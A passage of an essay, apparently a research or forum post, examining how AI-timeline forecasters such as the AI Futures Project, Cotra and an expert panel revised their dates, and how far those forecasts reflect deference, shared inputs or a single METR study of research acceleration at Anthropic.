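People who use this graph can share an error, as users of Bio Anchors did. The most obvious danger is that METR's tasks don't represent the work that matters. Greenblatt had expected AI's 50% horizon to be about 4 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, but by early 2026 it looked about 20 times longer. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thought it was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months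 of progress, and a factor of three equals about 6 months in the other direction.

METR tests new models as they appear, so a forecaster who has the growth rate wrong should find out within months. That is an advantage over Bio Anchors, whose growth rate many people left uncorrected in their forecasts for years. But forecasters can't learn from more data which horizon is long enough to replace an engineer. In August, the AI Futures Project conceded that perhaps no finite horizon is long enough, and called this a huge weakness of the method.

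### Three methods and a measurable case of deference

The August update added two other ways to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. One extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, and the other "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software engineers. Both produced dates close to the one from time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave basically the same answer "independently", and became slightly more confident.

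The three methods use different data, but they share the rest of the group's model, and the same people chose the inputs. They admitted in a footnote that they had tried not to look at the results first but might still have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before setting his inputs. The agreement between the methods is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between three separate teams would have been.

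The uplift method also offers a rare view of how much deference changed a forecast. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made engineers twice as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to making them 20 times as fast. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings. Surveys of Anthropic employees, adjusted for an unusually strong new model, implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. He used 5 months because he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

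| Doubling time | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months, from the surveys | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months, after deferring | 21 months | May 2028 |

In the simple version of the method, deference moved his forecast date about six months later. Deferring was probably sensible, because employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. It also moved him away from the earlier date that people usually accuse the community of copying.

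### *AI 2027* and the authors who moved away from it

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and describes, month by month, how AI might surpass people by the end of 2027. That date was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, his median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested treating the scenario's progress as faster than in about 80% of possible futures.

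Readers who took their date from the title of *AI 2027* adopted one earlier than any author's median. If members had been following the authors' forecasts instead, their own forecasts should have moved later over the following months. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July and to 2035 in November, while Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 in August and to 2030 in November.

Lifland changed his forecast in July after corrections to the group's model and after "downlift", apparently a reference to a METR trial in which software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI. In August, Kokotajlo said he had had a good conversation with Greenblatt and broadly agreed with him, though with somewhat different numbers. Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 in February had also reflected both people and evidence. He said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola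 Jurkovic, but that he probably found it convincing because events such as disappointing returns from larger training runs had already shaped his intuitions.

The group had good reason to stand by 2027, which had brought it worldwide attention, but it moved its forecasts later when progress was slower than it expected. This suggests that it wasn't simply defending its best-known date.

Some newspapers then exaggerated the change. According to the group's January 2026 correction, the coverage implied that the group had been confident about 2027, compared the old most likely year with new medians, and attributed forecasts based on Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo. Comparing Kokotajlo's old date of 2027 with Lifland's new date of 2035 would give a delay of eight years, but Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half. The group partly blamed itself because it hadn't displayed its old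 medians prominently.

In April 2026, both moved their AGI medians earlier again, by about a year and a half. Most of their reasons concerned AI's performance, including the faster growth in METR's time horizons and the rapid spread of coding agents. They also mentioned that researchers they respected at AI companies kept saying automated AI research was coming soon. They gave this little weight, but explained that they would have had good reason to doubt an automated coder would arrive by 2029 if nobody at the companies had expected one by then.

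Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts still hadn't converged by August. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that this was so even though Kokotajlo's median for AGI was less than two and a half years away. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning", and another reply, apparently from one of the authors, said they should discuss it more among themselves. Another commenter preferred forecasting groups to keep a variety of views without pressure to conform. Discussion might reveal who was wrong, but it might also just bring the two dates together, as happened with the Zurich students' guesses.

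### What a panel of outside experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to ask the same experts about AI repeatedly, which detects changes of mind better than surveying different people each time. The first results, published in November 2025, included three scenarios for 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks, and 28% to the "slow" one.

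*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from that month, objected to both the scenarios and the percentages. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and book a week's family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Experts who expected less progress had no lower option, and seeing three ambitious scenarios might have raised what they considered normal. A co-author of the report replied that experts were choosing the closest match, and that some had instead complained that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

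The percentages had a different problem. The institute hadn't asked how likely each scenario was. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Two experts could both answer 23% while holding quite different beliefs:

- Bea gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks 95% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't.
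- Carl gives it a 35% chance. He thinks only 60% would agree that it had happened, and 3% would choose "rapid" if it hadn't.

The institute defended the question as a way to score the experts' answers, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. But by early December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose "rapid".

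The dispute matters more for the level of the experts' forecasts than for changes in them. If the institute asks the same question again and the answer rises from 23% to 40%, the experts have probably come to expect faster progress, whatever the 23% meant. But 23% and 28% come from the panel's first survey, so they show only where the experts started.

Outsiders seem to have been too slow to expect progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. People with excellent records of predicting world events underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were mostly the only ones who overestimated it, and only slightly.

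This makes it less likely that early dates were just something effective altruists told each other. It doesn't show that they reached those dates on their own, because someone who copied an AI company's chief executive would also have scored well.

### Five days in November 2026

The biggest recent change in forecasts followed a single publication, METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

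Cotra responded the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. On 9 November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR's findings had moved many people towards shorter timelines (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

The AI Futures Project published its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down much. They meant, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had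 the shortest timelines in the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They named METR's study as the biggest single reason. By their calculation, progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They checked the new date in several ways.

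| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on what was happening at one company, Anthropic. If its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the company had an unusually good year, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

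In a sense, these forecasters were responding to evidence that almost none of them had seen. METR's researchers disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and people at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version.

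Readers who shortened their timelines that week were therefore trusting METR's judgment about evidence they couldn't examine. That was reasonable, since METR had unusual access and was open about what it had to leave out. But Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project were all interpreting the same study, so they didn't independently confirm the acceleration. Greenblatt also helped Cotra with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave her comments.

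Anthropic had said something similar earlier that week, when it told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But METR had studied the same company from the inside, so both accounts concern a single case of AI speeding up research. A similar study at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would provide a separate one.

Nobody appears to have repeated Clarke's question since October 2022, so we don't know whether forum users still rely on Cotra or have moved on to Kokotajlo, Greenblatt or METR.
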